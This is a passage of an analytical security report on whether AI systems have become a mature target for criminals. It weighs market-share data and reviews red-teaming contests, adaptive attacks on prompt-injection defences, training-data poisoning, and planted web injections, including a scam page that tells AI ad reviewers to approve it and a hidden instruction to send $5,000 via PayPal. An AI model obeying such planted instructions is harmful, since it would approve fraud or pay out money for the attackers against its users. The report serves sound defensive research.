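Each firm has a financial stake in the company its survey ranks first. Menlo states that it has invested in Anthropic, and The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* notes that a16z has invested in OpenAI. The results could also differ because the surveys covered different groups. Menlo's mid-2025 survey covered 150 technical decision-makers at large companies and startups building AI applications, and its December survey covered about 500 decision-makers at US companies. The a16z survey covered 100 executives at very large companies. Startups that write code with AI would raise Anthropic's share in Menlo's data, since Tully and colleagues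 put Anthropic at 54% of the coding market.

Langfuse's *State of LLMs September 2025* (2025) is based on usage records from more than 20,000 organizations, not a survey. Langfuse sells software that records what applications send to language models.

| Source | Date | What it measures | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tully and colleagues | 2023 | Companies' spending (estimate) | 50% | 12% | 7% |
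| Menlo Ventures | Mid-2025 | Companies' use | 25% | 32% | 20% |
| Langfuse | September 2025 | Recorded use by its customers | 55.3% | 7.3% | 13.1% |
| Tully and colleagues | Late 2025 | Companies' spending (estimate) | 27% | 40% | 21% |
| a16z | Late 2025 | Companies' spending (survey) | about 56% | – | – |

Langfuse's figure for OpenAI is close to a16z's, though Langfuse measures use and a16z measures spending. Langfuse's figure for Anthropic is less than a fifth of Menlo's estimate. Langfuse's customers aren't a random sample of companies, and its records leave out anyone who runs the software on their own servers. The a16z figures for 2026 are forecasts by the executives surveyed, who expected OpenAI to have 53% and Anthropic and Google 18% each.

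Whether any provider had half the market in 2025 therefore depends on the source. Whether AI met IBM's other condition, three or fewer technologies, depends on how strictly one reads it. IBM accepted the cloud market as consolidated when the top three providers had about 60%. By that standard, AI had already consolidated in 2023, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together had 69%, and their share was 88% in 2025. On a literal reading, AI never met the condition, because smaller providers still had 12% in the December 2025 estimate.

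IBM set no deadline, so its forecast is hard to prove wrong. It would be consistent with a decade with few attacks or with an attack next month. If criminals took as long to attack AI after the end of 2023 as they took to attack Active Directory after 2001, the wave of attacks would arrive around 2036.

A long delay is also less plausible for AI because the market changes quickly. Microsoft was still dominant when criminals eventually targeted it. OpenAI's share in Menlo's data halved in about 18 months, so a tool built specifically for its platform would have lost half its share of the market while the criminal was recovering the cost. Individual models are replaced even faster. Menlo found that within a month of Claude 4's release, 45% of Anthropic's users were on Claude 4 Sonnet, while the share using the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet had fallen from 83% to 16%. A tool that relied on the older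 model's quirks would have lost most of its targets, unless the attack also worked on the new one. But only 11% of the builders Menlo surveyed had switched providers in the previous year, so a tool aimed at a provider's accounts or login pages would have kept its targets for longer.

### Share, adoption and reach

IBM revisited the forecast in April 2025 and reported that large-scale attacks on AI had not materialized in 2024 (IBM, 2025). The company said AI had not yet reached the threshold: "Are we there yet? Not quite, but adoption is growing" (quoted in Network World, 2025). According to IBM, 72% of companies used AI in at least one part of their business in 2024.

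That figure measures adoption, but the threshold was about market share. Every company could use AI and still buy it from fifty different suppliers. IBM also didn't say how many attacks would count as large-scale. However, the same edition mentions an active campaign against a widely used open-source AI framework that had affected education, cryptocurrency and biopharma organizations.

Adoption may nevertheless matter more to an attacker than market share. Suppose no company uses more than one provider. If 10% of companies use AI and one provider has half the market, an attack on that provider reaches 5% of companies. If 72% use AI and the largest provider has only a quarter of the market, an attack on it reaches 18%, more than three times as many, even though its share is half as large.

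Menlo estimated that companies spent $3.5 billion on access to models in 2024 and $12.5 billion in 2025. OpenAI's share fell from 34% to 27% over that time, but the amount spent on its models rose from about $1.2 billion to about $3.4 billion. Spending is only a rough guide to the number of targets, because one large customer can spend as much as a thousand small ones. Still, OpenAI probably didn't become a less attractive target as its share fell.

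Companies also use more than one provider. In a16z's survey of large companies, 78% used OpenAI's models in production and 44% used Anthropic's. An attacker trying to reach as many large companies as possible would care about the 78%, not OpenAI's share of each company's budget. If IBM's argument is that a target must be present at most organizations, OpenAI had met that condition by late 2025, at least among the companies surveyed.

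IBM's *X-Force Threat Intelligence Index 2026*, published in February 2026, doesn't mention the 50% threshold in its executive summary, highlights or recommendations. IBM now says that AI has made attackers faster without changing their methods, and that they succeed mostly by exploiting basic weaknesses such as poor access controls.

The most direct evidence of criminal interest in AI systems is the more than 300,000 ChatGPT credentials that IBM's X-Force saw for sale in 2025. They came from infostealers, malware that copies passwords and other data from infected computers. In a blog post on the findings, *2026 X-Force Threat Intelligence Index* (2026), IBM's Limor Kessem says the people running this malware had added AI services to their targets.

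However, IBM adds that none of the credentials on sale were still valid and that they matched infections and leaks from 2024 or earlier. IBM also warns in the executive summary that criminals exaggerate their successes. The listings therefore show that people were trying to sell ChatGPT accounts, but they don't show that anyone could use them.

The credentials also fit the forecast only in part. As IBM would expect, criminals went after accounts for a popular product, ChatGPT. But they did it by adding ChatGPT to the target list of existing malware. That requires far less investment than building new tools, so an attacker doesn't need to wait for a product to have half the market. The 2024 forecast may have been right that popularity attracts criminals but wrong that they would need to make a large new investment first.

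### Concentration below the model

IBM's forecast refers to "a single technology" but doesn't specify which part of an AI system that is. Most of the available figures are for model providers, probably because investors want to know which provider is leading.

The market for models can become more varied while the market for the software around them becomes more concentrated. EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* reports that 81% of the executives in a16z's survey used three or more model families in testing or production, up from 68% a year earlier. A company with three model suppliers has good reason to install a gateway, which gives its applications a single connection to all three. Many companies may choose the same gateway, and it may store their API keys for every provider.

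A gateway holds the keys to the model accounts behind it, which makes it a more valuable target than any one of those accounts. Companies use LiteLLM as a gateway, but the download count for its backdoored version doesn't show its share of the gateway market, since the count could be the same whether that share was 5% or 50%.

Agent frameworks and plug-in registries raise the same issue. Many developers build on the same framework, and a malicious plug-in in a popular registry can reach users of several different agents. Ox Security's study shows how many of these components are available, but not how many people use each one. If half of all installations came from 100 plug-ins, criminals would have 100 obvious suppliers to compromise. If installations were spread evenly, a typical malicious plug-in would reach few users. Registries could publish installation counts, with automated downloads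 removed, to show which case is closer to the truth.

Some evidence suggests that criminals are already interested in shared components generally. IBM counted almost four times as many major supply-chain and third-party breaches as five years earlier. IBM also says that techniques once used almost entirely by states have spread to criminals, as happened with Active Directory. The count covers all software, so it doesn't show that criminals choose AI components in particular. Criminals could reach AI systems simply because those systems contain the kinds of packages they already know how to attack.

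Concentration also differs between uses of the same model, so the result of IBM's rule can depend on which market is measured. Anthropic's estimated 54% of the coding market passes IBM's threshold, but its 40% of the overall market doesn't. For an attack on programmers, the coding share is the relevant one.

### What makes an attack surface mature

Market share is a proxy for several conditions that one can check separately. To reuse one tool on many AI systems, an attacker needs them all to respond to it in the same way. The systems must also be able to do something useful for the attacker or hold something worth taking, and somebody has to build the tool.

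Active Directory was so convenient for attackers because it was uniform. IBM points out that most companies installed it in its default configuration, so attackers knew roughly what they would find inside a network they had never seen. AI systems seem to be becoming more alike in one respect. Tully and colleagues found that the share of AI applications that companies bought rather than built rose from 53% in 2024 to 76% in 2025. Customers of the same product have more in common than companies that each wrote their own, but their files and permissions still differ. The best measure of uniformity would be the fraction of installations on which the same attack works unchanged, and a market survey can't provide that.

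Judging by spending, most office products in 2025 still had limited authority to act for their users. Of the $8.4 billion that companies spent on general-purpose AI applications, Tully and colleagues attribute 86% to assistants that help a person with their work and 10% to platforms for agents. These categories overlap, since an office assistant may be able to send email, and EchoLeak worked against an office assistant. A better measure would be the number of systems that can make payments, send messages or run code without a person's approval. That number could rise quickly even if market shares stayed the same, because a supplier can add these abilities to a product that millions of people already have.

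The valuables an attacker can reach are the easiest part to observe. An agent needs access to data to be useful, and IBM describes agents that store chatbot credentials as an emerging risk. It says OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, has become notorious for poor security. Kessem adds that people reuse passwords, so a stolen login for a personal chatbot account may also open an account at work. But a stolen login's value depends on whether it still works, and the 300,000 expired ChatGPT credentials were worth very little as a way into ChatGPT.

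IBM tried to predict the arrival of reusable criminal tools. In the Active Directory case, a tool's release was a better guide to the timing of attacks than market share. Microsoft neared 50% of the server market 13 years before the criminal attacks of 2014, while Mimikatz came out three years before them. A researcher wrote Mimikatz, so it was public before criminals had invested much. This is only one example, and states had carried out attacks without Mimikatz in 2009. But the case suggests watching for published tools that make skilled attacks on AI systems routine, as well as for kits on criminal markets.

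Coding assistants probably came closest to meeting all these conditions by the end of 2025. Tully and colleagues report that half of developers used AI coding tools every day. Many of these tools can run commands, often on machines that hold passwords and access keys. The self-spreading malware of May and June 2026 exploited the tools' configuration files. This is roughly what IBM's forecast implies for the most concentrated part of the market. But criminals were already attacking developers through malicious packages in 2022, and the malware's writers may have used the configuration files simply as another way to run code on the same machines.

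## Laboratory attacks: what works, at what cost, and under what assumptions

Controlled tests can show how often the same attack works on different AI systems, which market surveys can't. They are also the best source for an attack's chance of success, and they give some idea of its cost. They provide much less information about what attackers earn, because the people attacking the systems in these tests are working for prizes or publications.

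### The Gray Swan competition

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the security company Gray Swan AI ran a public contest to make AI agents break their own rules. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and several model developers sponsored it. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built on 22 models. The agents had 44 simulated jobs, such as medical clerk and shopping assistant. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly.

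These totals give a success rate of 3.4% per attempt. The paper reports 12.7% because it counts successes per user session instead. Direct injections succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and indirect ones in 27.1%. When the goal was to make the agent take a forbidden action, the rates were 4.2% for direct injections and 36.8% for indirect ones.

The higher rates for indirect injection matter because it is the kind of attack an outsider can use. But participants saw immediately whether an attempt had worked. Someone who hides text in an email usually doesn't, so their success rate would probably be below 27.1%.

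The organizers paid $171,800 in prizes, or $2.77 per success, which leaves out most of the participants' labour. If each attempt took two minutes, an average success took about an hour of work, which is little if the result is worth thousands of dollars.

Some of the contest's goals, however, would earn an attacker nothing. In one scenario, participants had to make a pharmaceutical sales agent sell at least 1,250 vials of insulin at $350 or more each, when the law capped the price at $35. A customer who succeeded would owe at least ten times the legal maximum. Another scenario, obtaining a stranger's medical records, is closer to what a criminal might want.

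### One attempt and a hundred

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | At least one success in 100 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 3.4% (competition average) | 29% | 97% |

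An agent that resists 99% of attempts will therefore usually fail against someone who can try 100 times.

Attempts on the same system are seldom independent, though. Suppose the 1% is an average over 100 companies' assistants, and the attack always works on one of them and never on the other 99. An attacker who picks one assistant at random and tries it 100 times then has a 1% chance of success, instead of the 63% chance of at least one success if attempts were independent. Someone who tries each of the 100 assistants once expects one success in either case, so the difference matters most to an attacker who wants a particular victim. An attacker who sees what failed can also improve the next attempt, which can raise the odds above the table's figures.

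A person trying to jailbreak a chatbot can often make 100 attempts before the provider closes the account. If the victim uses a product that anyone can buy, an attacker can practise on their own subscription and send the victim only the attack that worked. But a criminal who emails instructions to one company's custom-built assistant may get only a few tries before a filter or an employee notices.

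Companies can also deliberately limit attempts. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes four layers of spam defence at Facebook. The first looks for automated behaviour, the second checks whether the account obtained its access legitimately, and the third looks for unusual activity. Only the fourth examines the content of a post. Blocked spammers usually can't tell which layer caught them, so they learn little from each failure.

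### Transfer between models

After the contest, the organizers selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including two that had not taken part. After one query, models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. Within 10 to 100 queries, most models had broken them in nearly all scenarios. Because the organizers chose attacks that had already worked, these rates apply to an attacker who has a collection of proven attacks, not to one starting from nothing.

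Attacks that succeeded against the most resistant models tended to work on weaker ones too, and models from the same developer had similar weaknesses. One template, with only the harmful request changed, worked in 45% to 58% of scenarios on three of Google's Gemini models, and in 33% on Cohere's Command-R and on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

When attacks transfer between providers, a divided market behaves more like a concentrated one. Suppose five providers each have 20% of the market, and an attack works on half of one provider's customers. Without transfer, it reaches 10% of all customers. If it also works on 30% of the other providers' customers, it reaches 34%. That is about two-thirds of the 50% it would reach if the first provider had a monopoly, even though each provider is well below IBM's threshold of half the market.

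Attacks probably transfer less often between real companies' systems than they did in the contest, where agents had the same instructions and tools whichever model they ran on. Musser and colleagues warn that attacks may not transfer when an organization keeps retraining its model or adapts it separately for many devices.

The contest's success rates also can't be treated as current, because the contest took place in early 2025 and developers have released many new models since. The results showed little relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, so a more capable successor isn't necessarily harder to hijack and would need to be tested.

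### Tests of published defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), some of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They tailored their attacks to each defence and got success rates above 90% against most of them, while the defences' inventors had mostly reported rates near zero.

The difference comes from how the attacks were chosen. Two of the defences help a model separate the user's request from untrusted text. A fixed set of known attacks got through them as little as 1% of the time, while an automated search that kept revising its attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. In a contest with over 500 participants, people found 265 successful attacks on one of these defences and 178 on the other. So a product may fail against someone who studies it even if the vendor truthfully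 claims that it blocks 99% of known attacks.

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a great deal of computing power and, in some tests, full access to the model's weights. They deliberately did not study how hard each defence was to break. They consider a defence insecure if a cluster of GPUs, the chips that run AI models, can break it in 24 hours. That is a sensible standard for judging defences, but a thief would have to pay for those 24 hours, which may cost more than one victim's data is worth.

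Automated attacks can also be slow. One well-known method takes 500 steps, with 512 queries at each step, to produce 20 tokens of attack text. That is 256,000 queries, or almost three days at one query per second. Nasr and colleagues report that expert humans routinely do better than such methods, so relying on a skilled person may still be the most efficient way to attack a language model.

### Poisoned training data

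A data poisoner has to act before the developer trains the model. Earlier researchers assumed that the attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, using models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

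The number of poisoned documents needed stayed almost the same as the data set grew. The largest data set was about 43 times the size of the smallest, so the share the attacker had to control fell by roughly that factor. The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples.

But the researchers controlled the training data, so they did not have to get their documents past a developer's filters. A real attacker would also have to wait for the developer to train and release the model, and then find a way to profit from the hidden behaviour. The result may not hold for the largest commercial models. Even Llama 3.3 70B, one of the models in the Gray Swan tests, has more than five times as many parameters as the largest model Souly and colleagues trained.

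### Attackers who guess

Much of the academic literature on attacking AI relies on gradients, which measure how a model's output responds to small changes in its input. Calculating them exactly requires access to the model's weights. Apruzzese and colleagues looked for signs that real attackers use gradients and found none they could confirm.

Researchers examined 9,174 web pages from July 2022 that a security company's phishing detector had marked as uncertain. They went through about 4,600 of them before they had 100 that might be deliberate attempts to fool the detector. The people behind these pages had blurred or cropped the logo of the company they were impersonating, or restyled or omitted its name. Phishers have used such tricks for decades.

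The researchers admit that they can't prove how anyone made a particular page. Their sample also can't include the most successful attacks, because a page that the detector confidently classified as harmless would not have been marked as uncertain. The evidence shows that simple tricks are common and sometimes work, but it can't rule out sophisticated attacks that nobody noticed. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of real intruders using gradients to evade detection, but it cites Apruzzese's work instead of offering new data.

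Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacking or defending AI from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only 20% included experiments on real AI systems. When they presented the review in 2023, they added that just three papers gave a cost in dollars and none counted human effort. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues point out that researchers often study models in isolation, while companies use them as parts of larger systems.

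Cost estimates that leave out human effort can make the wrong attack look cheap. In a 2021 contest, participants had to alter ten phishing pages so that seven detectors would miss them. Four teams succeeded completely. The winners used 320 queries, 97% fewer than the fourth-placed team's 9,982. But the winners were two people who finished on day 42, after spending part of that time watching their rivals. The third-placed entrant worked alone and needed 608 queries and 12 days. The fourth-placed team had apparently automated most of the work. A criminal who has to pay for labour might well prefer the third- or fourth-placed method, since queries often cost less than weeks of an expert's time.

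### Whether a robust model is worth buying

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that if few criminals use sophisticated attacks on models, most companies may not need to pay for robust models, which developers train to resist manipulation. Such training can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing as standard training, and the resulting model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

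Let A be the normal model's accuracy, q the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by switching to the robust model. The calculation assumes that every attack fools the normal model, while the robust model errs on attacks no more often than on other inputs. If every error costs the same and training is free, the robust model is worth having when

z < qA

If A is 95% and q is 1%, the company should accept a loss of accuracy of up to 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate. If attacks are rarer, the acceptable loss is smaller.

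In the 2025 peer-reviewed version of their paper, Raff and colleagues argue that an attacker with full knowledge of a model probably has easier options. For example, someone who can secretly alter a hospital scan to change a diagnosis could edit the medical record instead. They rate poisoning as unrealistic or impractical for an average company, but consider it realistic that attackers with limited access will trick a model into making mistakes. They make exceptions for governments, banks and successful suppliers of models that other companies build on.

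Even where attackers have made money by fooling a model, a better model may not be the best remedy. In China, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past a tax office's facial recognition and fraudulently obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues recommend fingerprints or, preferably, in-person registration.

### What changes when the model can act

Apruzzese's case studies and Raff's calculation mainly concern classifiers, which sort inputs into categories such as phishing and legitimate. The finding that attackers prefer easy methods should apply to agents too, but with language models the easy method can also be the most effective. Anyone can write instructions in ordinary language, and human participants beat the defences in every scenario Nasr and colleagues gave them. The lack of gradient-based attacks is therefore much less reassuring for agents than for phishing detectors.

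Apruzzese's advice to study the whole system still applies. If a person must approve every payment, an injection can fool the model without costing the company money, as long as the person notices.

Raff's simple formula becomes misleading because a hijacked agent can do far more damage than an ordinary error. If a successful attack costs k times as much as an ordinary error, the same assumptions give

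z < kqA / (1 − q + kq)

Suppose a model is 95% accurate and one input in 10,000 is an attack. If a successful attack costs the company the same as an ordinary error, the company should give up less than 0.01 percentage points of accuracy for a robust model. If a successful attack costs 1,000 times as much, the company should give up as many as 8.6 points. Paying a false invoice could easily cost 1,000 times as much as misfiling an email.

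But this calculation assumes the company can buy a model that resists attacks, and the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested didn't provide one. Raff's advice to reduce risk outside the model is therefore sounder than the formula. For an agent, that could mean removing its ability to send money.

Raff and colleagues reasoned that an attacker who had to alter a lot of data would do better to spend the effort elsewhere. This argument against worrying about poisoning is now weaker, because the results of Souly and colleagues suggest that a large model may not require much more poisoned data than a small one. An ordinary company that doesn't train models still has little reason to buy its own protection against poisoning, but it depends on its supplier to keep poisoned documents out of the training data.

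It is still useful to ask whether an attacker has an easier option than attacking the model, but for an outsider, emailing the company's assistant may already be the easiest option. Raff and colleagues expected attacks on models to become the easiest option eventually if companies improved only their conventional security. Agents could bring that about sooner by making models easier to attack.

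## Attacks recorded by web scans, product telemetry and decoy systems

Laboratory studies test attacks that researchers have chosen. To find out which attacks are used in practice, researchers have searched the public web for planted instructions, security companies have examined their telemetry (the records their products send back), and both have put decoy systems online to see who would target them. The web scans and telemetry described here record indirect prompt injection, while the decoys mostly attract people looking for exposed servers. All three methods record attempted attacks but rarely show whether they succeeded.

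### Planted text on the public web

Two teams searched Common Crawl, a public archive whose monthly snapshots hold 2–3 billion pages each. Google first looked for common phrases such as "if you are an AI". Its Gemini model then judged whether the text seemed out of place on the page, and people checked the results. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot (1.2 billion pages) for 3,963 phrases. The team then grouped similar matches and reviewed them by hand.

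Matches from web scans need checking because people who warn about prompt injection use the same words as people who attempt it. Most of Google's early matches were research papers, educational posts and security articles. Khodayari and colleagues rejected 57% of their matches in Common Crawl.

That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Page counts are a poor measure of how many people are planting instructions, because a site operator can put the same text on every page. These pages came from only 285 hosts (roughly, websites). Adding results from two search engines for internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts. Half of those hosts used the same template, which tells an AI system to repeat a fixed phrase forever. This looks more like the result of one operator or one piece of server software than of a thousand separate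 decisions, though the data don't show which.

Site operators placed 81% of the Common Crawl injections on their own sites. Another 18% came from people who supply content to a platform, such as job postings, and fewer than 2% were in comments and other user posts. Outsiders therefore planted very few of the injections on someone else's site, though a thief would probably do this to reach agents that visit well-known sites.

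It is hard to tell how fast the practice is growing. Google repeated its scan on several snapshots and found 32% more injections in its malicious category in February 2026 than in November 2025, but it published no count for either month. If there were 25 malicious injections in November, eight more would produce the whole increase, and a single site operator could quickly add that many.

Khodayari and colleagues checked Internet Archive copies of the pages that had injections in October 2025. Of the pages archived a year earlier, 66% already had an injection then. This result shows that many injections last, but it doesn't show how fast the total is growing, because the sample leaves out pages whose owners had removed an injection before October 2025. Removal is common, since about a third of the injections found in ordinary page elements were gone when the researchers revisited pages in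 January 2026.

### What the planted text is for

Google sorted the prompts it found by purpose. Besides pranks and self-promotion, it found site owners trying to add useful context to AI summaries of their pages, which it considers benign. At least one of the self-promoting prompts seemed to come from an automated marketing tool. One site owner who wanted to keep AI agents away directed them to a page that never finishes loading because it sends text endlessly.

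Google found only a few attempts at data theft, and the example it gave was a website author's experiment. It saw no significant use of the more advanced data-theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025. It also found commands to delete all the files on a user's computer, but thought they were unlikely to work.

Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, used the company's telemetry instead of a web archive. It published the share of injections with each aim, but not how many it found or over what period. Its categories roughly match some of those used by Khodayari and colleagues. Their column adds up to more than 100% because they allowed an injection to have more than one aim.

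| Aim | Khodayari and colleagues | Unit 42 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Make the AI system produce nonsense or irrelevant text | 55% | 28.6% |
| Keep AI systems from using the content | 27% | 8.1% |
| Detect AI bots | 20% | – |
| Promote a site, product or person | 10% | 8.1% |
| Run destructive commands | 1% | 14.2% |
| Get harmful content past an AI moderator | – | 9.5% |
| Trigger a payment | – | 6.2% |
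| Steal data | 0.1% | – |

A dash means the researchers didn't report that aim separately. The 0.1% for data theft represents 13 injections, nine of which were only attempts to make the AI system reveal its own instructions.

Both teams found that the most common aim was to make AI systems produce useless text. Khodayari and colleagues classify this as offensive, but a site owner who tells a crawler to print random numbers may be trying to stop it from copying the site. Unit 42 puts similar text in its lowest severity level, which it describes as playful, protective or non-malicious.

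The biggest difference is in destructive commands, which are 14 times as common in Unit 42's data. Palo Alto Networks sells web filtering, so its telemetry may include more suspicious pages than a general archive does. The 14.2% could also come from a small number of pages, but there are no counts to check this. Unit 42 rates severity by the harm an injection would do if it worked, so a hidden comment telling an AI system to delete its database counts as critical even if no system that reads the page has a database it can delete.

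The two teams also report different levels of concealment. Khodayari and colleagues found that 87% of injections were invisible to human readers, and about half of all injections were in HTTP headers, which a server sends with a page but browsers don't display. In Unit 42's telemetry, the most common method was plain visible text, at 37.8%. The teams may have defined visibility differently, since Unit 42 counts text in page footers, which few visitors read, as visible. A filter that removes hidden text before a model reads the page would stop most of the injections in the first sample but miss more than a third of those in the second.

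In December 2025, Unit 42 reported the clearest case of an injection with a criminal purpose. A scam page advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Its code contained 24 attempts to tell an AI system that the advertisement had already passed review and should be approved. If one of them works on an automated reviewer, the advertisement can reach paying victims.

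Unit 42 calls this the first known case of its kind, but says it knows of no confirmed success against any ad-checking system in use. It also counted 22 techniques for building injections across its data, but the scam page alone used many of them, so the count doesn't indicate how many attackers there are.

Payment fraud is less common, but two of the sites in Unit 42's report carried a hidden instruction to send $5,000 through PayPal. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, from Forcepoint, also describes one of these sites, so the two reports share some evidence.

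Sewani treats all ten examples as attacks, but some look more like jokes or puzzles. One asks for a secret API key and also tells the AI system not to reveal "the flag", which is what players look for in hacking contests. Another tells it to write a poem about corn, and the code around a third is labelled "AI funnies". Sewani thinks the label was meant to make the text look harmless to anyone who checked the code, but it could be accurate. He also suggests that identical wording on several sites points to organized tooling. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of injections, so reuse is common, but the identical wording could also come from people copying each other's jokes.

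### How often models follow planted text

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether injections taken from real web pages work. They asked 13 models to summarize 100 pages, each containing a different injection and presented in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of the 5,200 runs (1.6%).

The highest rate, 8%, was for small models reading plain text. Converting a page to plain text removes the formatting that would show a model that some of the text was hidden. Commercial models whose weights aren't public followed the instruction in five of 800 runs, or 0.6%. Low rates don't always mean that the models resisted. When models were given the full server response, including the headers, they followed the instruction in only 0.2% of runs, but 26% of the runs with this input failed, largely because it was too long. In six runs, a model flagged the instruction as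 malicious but still followed it.

These rates are far below the 27.1% for indirect injections in the Gray Swan competition, whose participants could adjust their attacks after each failure. The consequences were also smaller, since most of these injections would only have spoiled a summary. The models had no tools, so the test can't show whether an agent would have sent money or files.

The scan and the test together give a rough estimate of the risk from ordinary browsing. An agent that opened a million random pages would find planted instructions on about eight of them. If it followed 0.6% of those instructions, it would follow one about every 20 million pages. A small model that reads plain text and follows 8% of them would do so about once every 1.5 million pages.

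But the average across the whole web is almost irrelevant to an agent shopping for shoes, because agents don't open pages at random and attackers can choose where to put their text. Someone who wants to reach shopping agents will write a page that appears in searches for shoes. One site in Unit 42's report, which seems to have been made for this purpose, advertised running shoes and contained hidden instructions to buy them.

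### Decoy model servers

Web archives can't capture attacks on the software that runs AI models, so researchers record them with decoy servers that appear to have been left unprotected. Most imitate Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own machines. Ollama normally accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, but the documented way to share it with other users opens it to the network, and it doesn't require a password by default.

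Not everyone who contacts such a server is attacking it. Scanning means finding out whether a server exists and what it runs. Probing means checking whether it will accept commands or has a particular flaw, without taking anything yet. Exploitation means sending something that would produce data, money, computing power or control if it worked. Scans make up most of any count of "attacks" that includes all three.

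For *OllamaDrama* (2026), Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis ran four fake Ollama servers for 84 days, from June to September 2026. Two were in a commercial cloud and two were at a university. The servers had no model behind them and gave prepared answers. They received 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses.

| What the request asked for | Requests | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information about the software or the available models | 230,841 | 79.4% |
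| A response from a model | 56,063 | 19.3% |
| To download, create, upload or delete a model | 3,983 | 1.4% |

Even the requests for a response were mostly tests. More than half were simple arithmetic questions, such as seven times eight, which show whether a real model is answering and how capable it is. Only 19 asked for harmful material such as drug recipes.

In *InferD*, Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026) found a similar pattern on a single server that imitated 14 kinds of AI service. The server received 24,192 requests over eight weeks from May to July 2026. Requests for the home page or the list of models made up 64% of them, and 71% of the addresses sent only one request.

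The totals also depend heavily on a few very active addresses. One address sent 63,690 requests to a single decoy run by Elzer and colleagues, 22% of all the requests they recorded, while the typical address sent two or three requests to a decoy. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* reports 91,403 "attack sessions" on the company's Ollama decoys between October 2025 and January 2026. Two addresses accounted for 88% of them, all within 11 days. These two tried to reach more than 73 models, mostly with harmless messages such as "hi", probably to find badly configured servers that would give them free access to commercial models.

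GreyNoise thinks a professional attacker was behind those two addresses, because both have a long history of attempts to exploit other software. This inference is reasonable, but it rests on the addresses' past activity. The requests took nothing, and GreyNoise describes them as building a list of targets for later.

### Researchers in the traffic

Some visitors to decoys are other researchers, and separating them from criminals can change the result. GreyNoise recorded a second campaign, in which visitors tried to make the decoys contact outside servers. When asked to download a model, Ollama contacts whatever address is in the request. A visitor can therefore give the address of their own server, and if Ollama contacts it, that proves the flaw exists.

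This method is standard in security research, and GreyNoise concluded that the visitors were probably researchers or people seeking the rewards companies pay for reported flaws. Excluding them would leave mainly the 80,469 sessions from the two scanning addresses, so the total of 91,403 attack sessions includes very little evidence of actual exploitation.

Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Using Ollama's Model Downloader as a Server-Side Weapon* describes the same kind of test, which the security company's decoys recorded over three weeks in spring 2026. Zenity attributes the activity to threat actors. A check for a flaw looks the same whether the visitor plans to report the flaw or exploit it, so the traffic alone can't settle the disagreement.

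The academic studies can only partly separate the two groups. Hammouchi and Lenzini say that a substantial share of their visitors came from well-known scanning services, but give no figure. Elzer and colleagues warn that their data also include legitimate scanners. Of the 3,832 requests they recorded to download a model, 2,232 used names that appeared to be tests, many of them for models that don't exist. Another 1,512 named real models, including 501 that asked for versions modified so that they no longer refuse harmful requests. Those visitors may have wanted to run the models at the owner's expense, or may just have been checking whether the server would carry out the request.

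Decoys also make it harder to count real targets. Elzer and colleagues cite nearly 20,000 exposed Ollama servers listed by the search engine Shodan. Censys' *Ollama Drama* reports that more than half of the open Ollama hosts visible to Censys were in one Amazon network. Censys suspected that many of these were decoys, partly because some appeared to run an implausible number of unrelated services. If Censys is right, the counts overstate the number of real targets, and attackers waste some of their effort on decoys.

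### What visitors tried to take

A small part of the traffic was clearly exploitation. In Hammouchi and Lenzini's study, three addresses sent 601 requests, or 2.5% of the total, to the part of the decoy that imitated LiteLLM. The requests contained a program for stealing credentials. In the real software, anyone who can reach the feature for testing connections to tools can use it to run commands on the server.

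The program would have searched the server for about 80 kinds of stored secret, including keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud and the payment company Stripe. Three days after the first version arrived, the researchers received a larger one that also looked for credentials in Microsoft's cloud, so someone was still developing it. None of the three addresses belonged to the research scanners that Hammouchi and Lenzini checked. All three used the same unusual software identifier, which could mean one attacker or several people using the same tool.

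The researchers also planted fake credentials in their decoy, and nobody used them. This is weak evidence about whether criminals use stolen keys, because the decoy never ran the program that was supposed to find the fake ones. Hammouchi and Lenzini point out that a planted key is useful only once it gets into circulation.

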